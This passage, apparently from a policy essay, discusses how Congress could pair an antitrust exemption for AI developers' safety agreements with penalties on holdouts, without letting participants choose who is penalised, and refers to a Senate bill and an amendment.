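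A government can penalise holdouts without these risks. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between private parties, so it doesn't prevent Congress from taxing developers that stay out, making them liable for more of the harm they cause, or barring them from federal contracts. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court held in another 1961 case that railroads had not violated the Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt trucking companies.

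The government has to make the decisions itself, however. If an agency penalised whichever developers the participants named, an excluded company could argue that its competitors had arranged a boycott through the agency. The law should set the conditions for protection, and an official or independent overseer should decide who has met them.

Congress could combine the two forms of protection in one statute. In the five-developer example, four developers join the agreement if there is only an exemption, but adding the exposure of 20 for holdouts described earlier would bring in the fifth. The Senate bill and Latta's amendment contain only the exemption.
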